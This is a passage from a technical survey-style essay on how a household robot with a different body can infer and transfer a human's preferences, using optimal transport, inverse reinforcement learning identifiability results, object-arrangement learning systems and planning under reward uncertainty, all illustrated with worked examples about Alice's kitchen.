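Features on video at least have a common format. If Alice's state is a list of 20 joint angles and the robot's is a list of seven, there is no direct way to say how far apart the two are. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost, normally needs exactly that distance. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how the Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by comparing relations within each space. It looks for the matching Γ that minimises

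Σ |d_H(x, x′) − d_R(y, y′)|² · Γ(x, y) · Γ(x′, y′)

Here d_H is the distance between two of the human's states, d_R is the distance between two of the robot's, and Γ(x, y) is how strongly the matching ties the human's state x to the robot's state y.

Suppose Alice's states are "jar on the counter", "jar in hand" and "jar on the rack". The jar in hand is 1 unit from the counter and 2 from the rack, and the counter and rack are 3 apart. The robot has states p, q and r, with p and q 2 apart, q and r 1 apart, and p and r 3 apart. The only matching that preserves every distance pairs r with the counter, q with the hand and p with the rack. The calculation doesn't require knowing what p, q and r represent.

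In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) base the learner's reward on this matching. They compare how often the expert and the learner visit each combination of state and action, and the reward rises as the two patterns become more similar. They also work out when a policy that was optimal for the expert stays optimal after the transfer. Their simulated tests range from rotations and reflections of the expert's world to arbitrary transformations of its states and actions.

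In the jar example, symmetry can make the matching ambiguous. If Alice's hand is exactly halfway between the counter and the rack, and q is halfway between p and r, then swapping the counter and the rack gives a second matching that fits just as well. A robot that used this second matching would take the jars off the rack. The survey mentions methods that use a few known pairs of matching states as anchors, and here one pair would be enough.

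Different capabilities may be harder to handle than different formats. If distances represent travel time, the kitchen and the upstairs bedroom are close together for Alice but infinitely far apart for a robot on wheels, so no matching can preserve the distance between them. The reward also depends on how closely the robot's behavior matches the expert's, so the robot gets no reward for using abilities that Alice lacks.

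### Demonstrations the robot cannot follow

A robot can also deal with differences in capability by filtering demonstrations. It simulates each one with its own dynamics to work out how closely it could follow, then gives little or no weight in training to those it can't follow.

*SiMDex* (2026) takes a related approach, using selection and masking. It selects similar videos from a collection of first-person human videos to train a two-handed robot, then learns only from the parts of those videos that both bodies share. The robot's action at each step is a list of 88 numbers. The human videos supervise the 42 that describe wrists and fingertips, while only robot data supervises the numbers for the robot's own arms and hands. This is a partial correspondence in Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's sense.

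Filtering makes sense for learning a policy, but it can discard the best evidence about a reward. Suppose Alice climbs onto a chair to put medicine on the top shelf. Climbing lowers her reward by 2, and β is 1. If she doesn't care where the medicine is, she climbs with probability 0.12. If having it on the top shelf raises her reward by 4, the probability is 0.88. One climb favours the view that she cares by 7.4 to 1. A robot that can't climb would discard this demonstration as impossible to follow, and might then leave the medicine on a coffee table. It should still use the demonstration to infer what she wants, even though it can't copy her movements, as the two-body version of Deep RLSP would.

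### Policies and rewards in 2025 and 2026

*EasyMimic* (2026) sorts methods for learning from human videos into three groups. Some edit the videos so that the person looks like a robot, while others extract more abstract information, such as a reward function or a list of subtasks. The third group trains representations or policies that align the human and the robot directly. EasyMimic belongs to this group. It standardises how hands look and converts the path of a human hand into joint movements for a robot arm.

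Several other recent systems also transfer policies. *BATCH* (2026) aligns human and robot recordings in time so that a policy can learn from both. It cites progress rewards like XIRL's as an earlier use of such alignment. *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) represents a human movement as the paths of a few points across the image, generates a video of a robot moving in the same way, and converts the video into actions. It argues that earlier methods often need reinforcement learning or paired data, or fail when the two bodies differ too much in shape.

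The first objection counts against most reward-based methods. A robot can't act on a reward until it has planned or practised with it, whereas a policy can be learned directly from recordings. Avoiding practice is an advantage in a home full of vases. But a policy learned from recordings remains tied to what people did in them, even if the robot's own examples are given more weight. The co-training study sampled equal numbers of human and robot examples for each update. With 900 human examples and 100 robot examples, each robot example counts nine times as much as a human one. This weighting makes the policy fit the robot's body better, but the robot still doesn't learn why the people acted as they did.

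### Learning where things go

The methods above use observations of people moving. A household robot will more often find the objects already in place, as in Alice's room, and several systems learn a user's preferences from such arrangements. Most reproduce outcomes by predicting where the user would put new objects or how they would arrange things in a new room.

*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) introduced NeatNet, which compresses a user's arrangement of a scene into a short list of numbers, the user's preference vector. A second network takes this vector and a set of objects and predicts a position for each object. To rebuild many positions from a few numbers, the networks have to learn habits that affect several objects at once. They also use the objects' names, so NeatNet can place a laptop it has never seen near the user's other computer equipment.

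The researchers collected arrangements from 75 people in a simulator, trained NeatNet on 67 of them and tested it on the other eight. Each of the eight scored the results for tidiness from 0 to 10 by their own standards. When NeatNet rebuilt a scene that the user had already arranged, it scored 8.8 on average, slightly more than the user's own arrangement at 8.5, because it had evened out small errors in placement. For a scene it had not seen that user arrange, it scored 9.7, against 5.9 for copying a random other user. That last test was fairly easy, because the scenes contained abstract shapes that people had to line up by shape or by colour, and people can disagree about how to arrange a kitchen in many more ways.

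When the researchers limited each user's vector to two numbers and plotted the vectors for dining tables, left-handed and right-handed users fell into separate groups. NeatNet's vectors encoded handedness based on where people put their cutlery, but the model did not represent it as a fact about their bodies. If Alice is left-handed, a robot using her vector would lay her place correctly but would probably lay a right-handed guest's place the wrong way round.

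*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) replaces the trained vector with a written rule. The user types a few examples, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and black shirts in the closet, and a large language model summarises them as "light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet". The model then applies the rule to new objects. On 96 written scenarios, it chose the right place for 91% of new objects. That fell to 79% when it used the examples without summarising them, and to 46% when it had no examples and relied on common sense.

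On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. None of the failures came from choosing the wrong place. The overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects, the classifier recognised 95.5% of those, and the robot carried out 96.2% of its movements successfully. These rates multiply to 85%. TidyBot also learned whether to place an object gently or toss it. This small piece of policy transfers without trouble because the user chooses between two movements the robot can already make.

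The 91% depends a good deal on how consistent the preferences were. The scenarios follow clear rules, and the 40 people who compared the results with another method's judged how well they fitted the given examples, not how they would like their own homes arranged. Ramachandruni and Chernova later tested a variant of TidyBot on their users' shelves. It put 44% of objects where the user had, compared with 28% for NeatNet and 59% for their own system. The comparison isn't exact, since the TidyBot variant learned from only one of five earlier arrangements, picked at random, and NeatNet had little training data for each set of shelves. Still, the drop from 91% to 44% fits their finding that real users are less consistent than written rules.

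When the shelves were nearly empty, all the models predicted which objects belonged together more accurately than which shelf to put them on. Groupings should also transfer more easily to a new home or a different robot body, because keeping mugs together makes sense in any kitchen, while the best shelf depends on the room and on who has to reach it.

### What an arrangement leaves out

A system that copies arrangements also copies the mistakes in them. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that one stray placement, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, could mislead their system. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that earlier methods generally assume everything already in the room is in the right place. The paper adds a dataset of rooms with misplaced objects, and its system passes uncertain decisions to a language model and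 leaves irrelevant objects where they are. This approach helps with occasional slips, but not with consistent mistakes like Alice's wet plates.

Other facts about an object may not show in its position. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes ownership, emotional value and an object's special role for its user in what a household robot should know. A chipped mug at the back of a cupboard might be rubbish, a guest's property, or the last thing Alice has from her grandmother. A robot that only predicts positions would put it back in the same place in all three cases. The difference matters once the robot can do something else with the mug, such as throw it away.

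*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* comes closest to modelling the reasons. Its reward for an arrangement is a weighted sum of four scores, one for each kind of preference, so it has the same linear form as the rewards in RLSP. To get the weights, the researchers asked people to arrange a virtual kitchen and living room and then rate statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". The 63 participants disagreed widely about where things should go. On average, two of their arrangements shared only 27% of the distinct placements that appeared in either. Using the weights of each of four selected participants, the planner put 40% to 90% of objects where that participant had put them. It did worst for a participant who rated all four reasons equally important.

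A robot could in principle infer the weights from the arrangement instead of asking, but one arrangement may not be enough to separate them. In the researchers' example, a mug sits beside a kettle, which is convenient for someone who makes tea every day and also suits the layout of the room. The questionnaire answers about habit and layout also overlapped. As with the batteries in RLSP's toy-train world, either explanation predicts what the robot sees, so the robot can tell them apart only when something changes.

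These studies judged success by how often a system matched a user's placements or by how people rated the result, and a system can do well on both without learning the reasons for the placements. None of them tested for those reasons, which researchers could do by letting a user arrange a kitchen, moving the kettle to the other end of the room, and comparing where the user and the system would now put the mugs. A robot that had learned only the arrangement would put the mugs back in the old place, while one that had learned that Alice wants mugs near the kettle would move them, and any robot able to carry a mug could act on that preference.

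## When an inferred reward holds for an agent with other capabilities

Even if what Alice values doesn't depend on her body, the robot has only an estimate of it. Estimates that fit her behaviour equally well may lead to different actions when the robot's body differs from hers.

Suppose Alice keeps her cups on a low shelf. Under reward A, a cup is worth 2 on the low shelf and 0 on the high shelf. Under reward B, a cup is worth 0 on the low shelf and 1 on the high shelf, where a child can't reach it, but lifting it there strains Alice's shoulder, which subtracts 3. The high shelf is therefore worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her. The low shelf is better for her by 2 under both rewards, so with β = 1 she chooses it with probability 0.88 under either one. Watching her put away more cups won't show which reward is hers, because both give each choice the same probability.

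Now a robot takes over storing and fetching the cups, and it has no shoulder to strain. If A is right, it should use the low shelf, which is better by 2. If B is right, it should use the high shelf, which is better by 1. A robot that thinks A and B equally likely expects the low shelf to be better by 0.5, so it carries on as Alice did. (If Alice still fetched the cups herself, her strain would count again.)

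Observing a taller housemate who shares Alice's reward but can lift without strain would help distinguish A from B. He would choose the low shelf with probability 0.88 under A and 0.27 under B. If he puts a single cup on the high shelf, that favours B by about 6 to 1, and the robot should switch shelves. Alice would provide the same evidence if she had a step stool that removed the strain. Both observations help because the person's abilities change while the reward stays the same.

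### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

The theory of transfer starts from how a reward can change without changing behaviour. Most of the theory concerns agents who plan without a fixed end point and discount the future, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two kinds of change to rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

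The first is potential shaping:

R_2(s, a, s′) = R_1(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns each state an arbitrary number. Alice later loses whatever she gained by entering a state, either when she leaves it or gradually while she stays. The total changes by −Φ of the starting state over any endless trajectory, and she can't influence where she starts, so her best policy remains the same.

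This cancellation works for any body with the same discount factor, as long as the reward depends on the state that actually follows. It can fail if an algorithm stores the reward by state and action only, because the added terms then include a prediction of where Alice's action leads. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out this problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, let γ be 0.9, let Φ be 10 when a cup is on the rack and 0 otherwise, and suppose that Alice's push slides a cup from the counter onto the rack. The shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for pushing, then −1 for every step the cup stays on the rack. Those later terms total −9 after discounting, so she gains nothing. If the robot's push knocks the cup onto the floor, the robot still gets the 9 but none of the −1 terms. It will push cups off the counter unless the rest of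 the reward penalizes that by more than 9.

The second change is redistribution over next states. It alters the reward for particular results of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same:

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · R_1(s, a, s′) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · R_2(s, a, s′)

Suppose Alice has a shaky hand. When she aims a cup at the middle hook, it ends up on the upper, middle or lower hook with equal probability. One possible reward gives 1 for each hook. Another gives −1 for the middle hook and 2 for each of the others. Aiming at the middle is worth 1 on average under both, so an observer can't tell from her aim which reward is hers. A robot with a steady hand always hits the middle hook when it aims there, which is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. Redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual results but keeps their average the same, can also assign any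 reward to a result Alice has no chance of producing, even if the robot could produce it easily.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for both Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy policies, two rewards lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution or both. So if the robot knows Alice's complete policy and has the right model of her, only these differences remain undetermined. They don't change how the rewards rank policies, provided the dynamics and discount factor are Alice's.

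### Why no guarantee covers every change

This guarantee does not extend to a robot that moves differently. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics change at all, the rewards that fit Alice's policy do not all have the same optimal policies under the new dynamics. They also measure how far apart these rewards can be, on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank policies in the same order in the new environment, to 1, where the orders are opposite. For any policy the robot observes, the distance between rewards that fit it reaches 1 or comes arbitrarily close. This holds even if the dynamics differ only slightly and in a single state.

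In a slippery gridworld, an agent that tries to move right lands to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. Two different reward functions can both give an average reward of 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. Once the floor is no longer slippery, moving right earns more under one function, while moving left earns more under the other.

They prove a similar result for discounting. Suppose an agent can go from s_0 to s_2 directly or through s_1. Adding γX to the reward for the step from s_0 to s_1 and subtracting X from the reward for the step from s_1 to s_2 makes no difference to an agent with discount factor γ, because the subtraction comes one step later and is multiplied by γ. If X is 100 and Alice's γ is 0.9, the first step gains 90 and the second loses 100, which she discounts to 90, so the changes cancel. A robot with a γ of 0.99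 discounts the loss only to 99, so it undervalues the route through s_1 by 9.

A robot could easily have a different γ just because it is faster. If it takes ten steps in the time Alice takes one, it must discount by the tenth root of her 0.9, or about 0.99, per step to value the next hour as she does.

These worst-case results show that behaviour can't rule out perverse rewards, but not that such rewards are likely. Few people want their cups on the upper and lower hooks but not on the middle one. Skalse and Abate discuss how such background knowledge could help. If the true reward is probably simple, an algorithm that looks for simple rewards will exclude some of the dangerous alternatives. The robot then relies on an assumption about people as well as on what it observed.

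### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues show why a reward that depends only on the state, like RLSP's, helps with transfer. They call a learned reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if its optimal policy matches that of the true reward under all of those dynamics. They prove that only a state-only reward can be disentangled from all dynamics. They also prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour is disentangled from all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only and the original dynamics meet a condition they call decomposability.

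A simple case shows how the condition works. Suppose two state-only rewards, r and r′, fit Alice's behaviour equally well, all her actions have certain results, and she can always leave things as they are. The rewards can then differ only by a shaping term, so for every action available in state s,

r′(s) − r(s) = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. The next state is s if she leaves things alone and some other state s′ if she acts. The right side must have the same value in both cases, so Φ(s′) = Φ(s). Repeating this step shows that Φ is the same in every state she can reach from s. The two rewards therefore differ by a constant across these states, which doesn't affect anyone's choice of action.

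The argument covers only the states that Alice's own actions connect. The cup example satisfies it, even though A and B transfer differently, if we count strain as part of the state:

| Result | Reward A | Reward B | Who can bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the low shelf, no strain | 2 | 0 | Alice, the housemate and the robot |
| Cup on the high shelf, Alice strained | 0 | −2 | Alice |
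| Cup on the high shelf, no strain | 0 | 1 | The housemate and the robot |

A is higher than B by exactly 2 in both results that Alice can bring about, so the difference is constant and we can't infer it from her behaviour. In the remaining row, B is higher than A by 1. Restricting the reward to states has removed the perverse alternatives among the results she can produce, but it can't determine the value of a result that only the robot and the housemate can produce.

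Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues developed from this theory, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's, much as GAIL does. It builds the classifier around a score with two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

The term g is the reward to transfer, and h absorbs any shaping. In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, g ideally equals the true reward plus a constant. Without separate g and h terms, the score converges to a measure of how good each action is compared with the expert's other options. That score helps a learner with the same dynamics as the expert, but it depends on those dynamics. GAIL's classifier is even less useful for transfer because it outputs 0.5 for every state and action once training succeeds.

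Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by learning a reward in one simulated environment and training a new policy on it in another with significantly different dynamics. They report that state-only rewards still led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. On tasks without a change in dynamics, AIRL did about as well as GAIL. The demonstrators were policies trained on a known reward, so the true reward suited the method by construction. *f-IRL* (2020) learns a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. It uses the same definition of a disentangled reward and also claims to recover the true state-only reward up to a constant.

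AIRL has had mixed results since then. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several studies in which its rewards transferred poorly, and whose explanations include an unrealistic decomposability condition. They propose a different condition. Let P be the matrix of probabilities with which the expert's own policy leads from each state to each other state, I the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. Their condition is

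rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. They use random matrix theory to argue that a large random matrix almost always meets the condition. They conclude that the poor results come from the reinforcement learning algorithms used with AIRL, and recommend one algorithm for learning the reward and another for using it.

The condition looks too weak, though. Suppose a world has two states, and every action leads to the first state with probability 0.75. The rows of P − I are (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75), so the rank is 1 and the condition holds. But the expert has no reason to prefer one action to another, because they all have the same effect, so her behaviour fits every state-only reward.

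A better test compares the effects of different actions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) describe one in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on earlier work by Cao and colleagues. The test subtracts each action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences into one matrix. One expert is enough to identify an action-independent reward, up to a constant, if and only if this matrix has rank |S| − 1. In the world where actions make no difference, every entry is zero, so the condition correctly fails.

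### Two people with different abilities

Rolland and colleagues are mainly concerned with rewards that may also depend on the action, for which one expert isn't enough. They assume that the robot knows the expert's complete policy π and that it follows the maximum causal entropy model, with λ = 1/β for how random her choices are. Then the reward must have the form

r(s, a) = λ · ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

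where v(s) is the value of being in state s. Any choice of v gives a reward that fits, so with 100 states there are 100 numbers that her behaviour doesn't determine.

If a second expert has the same reward, it can be written with the same formula using his own policy, dynamics and values. The two formulas must agree for every state and action. With 100 states and five actions, this gives 500 linear equations in 200 unknown values. One combination of the unknowns always remains free, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither expert's behaviour. The reward is identifiable up to that constant if and only if the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1, which is 199 here.

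A smaller version of the cup problem shows why the experts need different abilities. The cup is either low or high, the actions are "put it low" and "put it high", and γ is 0.9. For two tall housemates, who succeed at both actions, the matrix has rank 2, but it needs rank 3. If a version of Alice who can never reach the high shelf replaces one of them, the cup ends up low whichever action she takes, and the rank rises to 3.

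Alice's behaviour is useful here because her attempts at the high shelf always fail, so both actions lead to the same result. Any preference she shows between them must come from the actions themselves, for example because one takes more effort. Once the robot has learned this preference, it can infer from the housemate's choices how much he values having the cup high. This only works if the robot sees what Alice attempts, because the cup would be on the low shelf in her finished kitchen either way.

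Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can make the reward identifiable, even up to a constant, if the state includes a variable that develops independently of the actions and of everything else, such as the weather. Alice's behaviour might show that she brings the cushions in when it rains, but not how much she values a dry summer. The robot doesn't need to know that if it can't affect the weather either. But if it can adjust a heating system that none of the observed people could control, it needs to know how she values the indoor temperature.

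A reward is easier to identify when it is limited to a weighted sum of known features, and easier still when there are fewer features. This helps RLSP, whose rewards are linear, provided the features include what Alice cares about. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which data from several experts is enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous. A robot only has to resolve the ambiguities that affect its own choices.

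### How different the abilities must be

The rank condition assumes that the robot knows each expert's policy exactly. In practice the robot has a limited number of demonstrations, so the condition is of little use if it barely holds. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example. The first expert acts in the same futile world, where every action leads to the first state with probability 0.75. In the second expert's world, one action in one state has a very slightly different effect from the others, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. The true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. The opposite reward, −1 in the second state and 0 in the first, fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With a finite set of demonstrations, the robot could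 easily infer this opposite reward. It would then tend to leave the second state in a new world where it could choose to stay there.

The rewards that fit each expert can be pictured as a line, with the true reward where the two lines cross. Errors in the data widen each line into a band. The bands overlap in a small area around the true reward if the lines cross at a right angle, but in a long one if they are almost parallel, so an estimate can fit both experts and still be far from the true reward.

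Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle is always zero, because a constant reward fits every expert, so they use the second, θ. If the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within ε̂, its best policy in any other environment loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (η · σ · sin²(θ/2))

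where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. With the constants held fixed, the guarantee for an angle of 1 degree is about 6,600 times weaker than for 90 degrees.

Even at 90 degrees, the guarantee may be too weak to use. With the usual entropy model, the bound includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). For five actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 244 million. The bound also gets worse as the experts act less randomly, because a person who rarely takes the second-best option reveals little about how much worse it is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are sufficient conditions for the worst case, and that later work may improve the constants.

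Their experiments suggest that the angle matters in practice too. They simulated two experts on a grid, each with wind from a different direction. They then tested the learned reward in two new environments, one with a third wind direction and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions swapped. Stronger wind made the experts' dynamics differ more and increased the angle. As predicted, the learned reward then came closer to the true one and transferred better to both new environments.

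They also prove that a reward inferred from a single expert can't transfer exactly, even to dynamics very close to hers, unless something restricts the possible rewards. But if a small loss is acceptable, it does transfer to dynamics that are close enough. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that the slightest change in dynamics can allow rewards with opposite rankings, because they place no limit on the size of a reward. Suppose Alice's hand is now fairly steady, and a cup aimed at the middle hook lands there 98% of the time and on each of the others 1% of the time. The middle hook could be worth −1 and the average reward still be 1 if the other hooks were worth 99 each. But if a robot with a perfectly steady hand knows that every hook is worth between −10 and 10, the middle one must be worth between 0.82 and 1.22, and the robot can safely use it.

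The other guarantees also avoid the impossibility result by assuming more than it does. Fu and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state. Rolland and colleagues add a second expert and exclude rewards that depend on an action's result. Transfer between bodies can therefore still work, but one person's behaviour can't justify it without further assumptions, and those assumptions have to be true of Alice. If she cares about how something happens as well as how it ends up, a state-only reward will be wrong.

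### Choosing which abilities to observe

If different dynamics provide the evidence, a robot that can influence what it observes should choose the most informative ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with a fixed set of dynamics in which it can ask an expert to demonstrate. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their method has two phases:

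1. Watch the expert in each of the available dynamics in turn, until the estimate of the weights is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. Work out how much each of the dynamics would reveal about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. Watch the expert in the most informative one, update the estimate and repeat.

They judge how informative a demonstration would be by calculating how much the expert's best policy would change if the weights changed slightly. If a change in the weights leaves her best policy the same, no number of demonstrations in those dynamics will reveal that change.

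After the first phase, the largest loss in any of the available dynamics provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of available dynamics affects only the length of the first phase, not this rate. For dynamics outside the set, the bound has a second term, which comes from the parts of the reward that matter there but that none of the available dynamics reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. For example, if everyone the robot can watch strains to reach the high shelf, it will never learn from their demonstrations whether a cup placed there without strain is worth having.

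In one experiment, each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten randomly generated dynamics, with 20 states and five actions. The figures below are each method's largest loss across 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| Method | Training dynamics evenly different | Training dynamics unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
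| Active choice after the first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each of the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one of the dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied in one of the dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when some dynamics were much more informative than others. In the last two rows, a reward learned from only one set of dynamics did worse than a policy copied without inferring a reward. The learned reward did much better than the copied policy only when it came from several dynamics. This is a worst-case measure on small artificial problems, but it shows that learning a reward doesn't guarantee better transfer than copying a policy.

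In another test, the learner chose among 100 mazes of 49 squares with rewards at three goals. When it chose actively from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the expert wandered at random, which showed that she was indifferent between the squares she could reach. This is the same kind of evidence as Alice's futile attempts to reach the high shelf.

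Villin and colleagues recommend their method for settings where changing the environment is easier than getting a demonstration, which may sometimes be true in a home. A robot could bring Alice the step stool and see where she puts the next few cups. Then it would not have to assume that the housemate values the same things she does.

### From watched behaviour to a finished room

All the guarantees above rely on observed behaviour, either a complete policy or a set of recorded trajectories, but the robot in Alice's room has only s_0. The guarantees also assume that the model of the expert's choices is roughly right, which is doubtful for people who make systematic mistakes.

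The negative results still apply to inference from a room. If two rewards lead Alice to the same policy, each possible final state is equally likely under both, provided that her starting state and dynamics are the same. A room therefore can't resolve any ambiguity that her complete policy would leave. The guarantees don't carry over in the same way, because many policies could have produced the same room. Ten cups on the low shelf don't show how often she tried the high shelf and gave up. No theorem in these papers gives conditions under which a single final state identifies a transferable reward.

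The theorems that use several experts also assume a common set of actions. Rolland and colleagues compare what the same action does for each expert, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether the reward transfers to an agent whose actions are the same but have different effects. A reward for pinching a lid has no obvious meaning for a robot with a suction cup. A state-only reward avoids this problem, but whatever Alice dislikes about her actions must then appear as features of the state. The strain of lifting leaves no trace in a kitchen, so the robot would have to learn from another source that lifting hurts her.

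A house shared by two people with different abilities seems to provide the evidence the theorems require, since both have shaped it, but the robot also needs to know who did what. If it knows that the housemate put a cup on the high shelf, the cup favours reward B by about 6:1. If each person is equally likely to have put it there, the ratio falls to about 3.6:1. For a cup on the low shelf, which favours A, the same uncertainty lowers the ratio from 3.3:1 to about 1.5:1.

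## Things the robot can do that the human never did

A robot can infer everything that Alice's room reveals about her preferences and still know nothing about states she never had reason to bring about. In Shah and colleagues' example of a room with a far-away vase, Alice walks from the bottom left corner to the black door, and no sensible route would have broken the vase. RLSP therefore gives broken vases almost no weight, and the robot, which has a different task, walks through the vase.

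A robot that follows only the specified reward breaks the vase too. A robot that uses either the deviation penalty or relative reachability avoids breaking it, because neither method depends on where Alice walked. Alice and the robot have the same body in this test, which shows that a different task is enough to put the robot in a situation the evidence doesn't cover.

The sums from the first vase room show how weak the evidence is here. In that room, Alice had to make a detour of 1 to avoid the vase. Suppose that in this one she would have to make a detour of 6 to break it. Treat her trips as independent, with β = 1, and let an intact vase be worth either 3 or nothing to her. On each trip,

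P(vase stays whole | she doesn't care) = 1 / (1 + e^−6) = 0.9975

P(vase stays whole | it is worth 3) = 1 / (1 + e^−9) = 0.9999

Five trips with the vase intact favour "she cares" by only 1.01 to 1, compared with 377 to 1 in the first room. Reaching 10 to 1 would take nearly a thousand trips.

The robot did go round the vase when it treated every starting point as equally likely. One of them is the purple door, and the shortest way from there to the black door goes through the vase. If Alice had started there and didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that all five trips began in the corner or that all five began at the purple door, where avoiding the vase carries a penalty of 1. An indifferent Alice then leaves the vase whole 49% of the time and one who cares leaves it whole 76% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour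 of caring rises to about 1.5 to 1.

This repair depends on the robot not knowing where Alice started. If it found out that she had set out from the corner, the ratio would fall back to 1.01 to 1 and the robot would break the vase, even though it had learned nothing new about what she wants. The repair also fails if Alice could not have broken the vase from any starting point, as with a vase on a ledge three metres up.

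### More abilities, more untested states

If a robot can reach higher than Alice, it can knock things off a ledge that is too high for her. A stronger robot can drag the wardrobe across the floorboards and scratch them, which Alice has never done because she can't move the wardrobe. A faster robot can create situations she never has, even by repeating something she does herself. In the apple world, RLSP learns a positive weight on apples in the basket from the two that Alice picked. Because the reward is linear, the two-hundredth apple counts for as much as the second, so a fast robot will strip the trees even though Alice may have wanted only a few apples.

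The inferred reward can omit something Alice cares about in these states. RLSP gives no weight to scratched floorboards, so the robot will scratch them whenever that saves it a little effort. The reward can also include a preference Alice doesn't have, such as the negative weight RLSP gave to spare batteries. The robot will then spend effort to produce states she doesn't want.

Strong optimisation makes such errors more serious, because the option with the highest estimated value is often one that the robot has overrated. Suppose the robot has several new options, all worth exactly 0 to Alice, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With ten options, the best-looking one will seem to be worth about 1.5 on average. With 100 options that rises to 2.5, and with 1,000 to 3.2, while Alice still gets 0. A robot with the right prior would lower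 its estimates enough to correct for this, but Alice's room doesn't show how widely the values of things she never did vary. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, likewise expect more capable systems to be better at finding gaps in what their designers specified.

### Planning for the bad cases

One remedy is for the robot to keep a distribution over rewards, so that it can distinguish "she doesn't mind" from "I have no evidence". Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, do this for rewards that a designer writes by hand. They call the written reward a proxy and treat it as evidence about the true one. The designer probably chose it because it produced good behaviour in the training environment she had in mind. The probability of the true weights w, given the proxy, is then

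P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ) / Z(w)

Here φ lists the feature totals that a robot following the proxy would collect in the training environment. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. If the training environment contains no lava, the total for lava is zero under every proxy. The weight on lava then has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), so the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was before.

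The robot must also account for uncertainty about the reward weights when it plans. If it maximises expected reward, it behaves as though the average weights were certain. A robot that assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 will treat it as worth 0 and take a short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible weights and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across that sample.

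In one test, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps are 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot has no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Robots that planned for the worst case ran into lava less often than robots that took the designer's proxy reward literally. All the methods did much worse when the designer wrote the proxy in terms of a classifier's labels for dirt, grass and target. The classifier could mistake a lava square for a target, which misled the robots that took the proxy literally. The worst-case planners did worse because their inference had to work with the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw measurements.

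Alice's robot meets new terrain because of its own abilities, but the same reasoning applies. The version of RLSP that samples weights could supply the distribution. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of how much the planning rule can matter. A learner has a fairly precise estimate of the reward for every square except one, which lies on the short way to the goal. When it plans with its average estimate, the short way scores 8.0 and the detour 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the estimated reward, the short way drops to 2.7 and the learner takes the detour.

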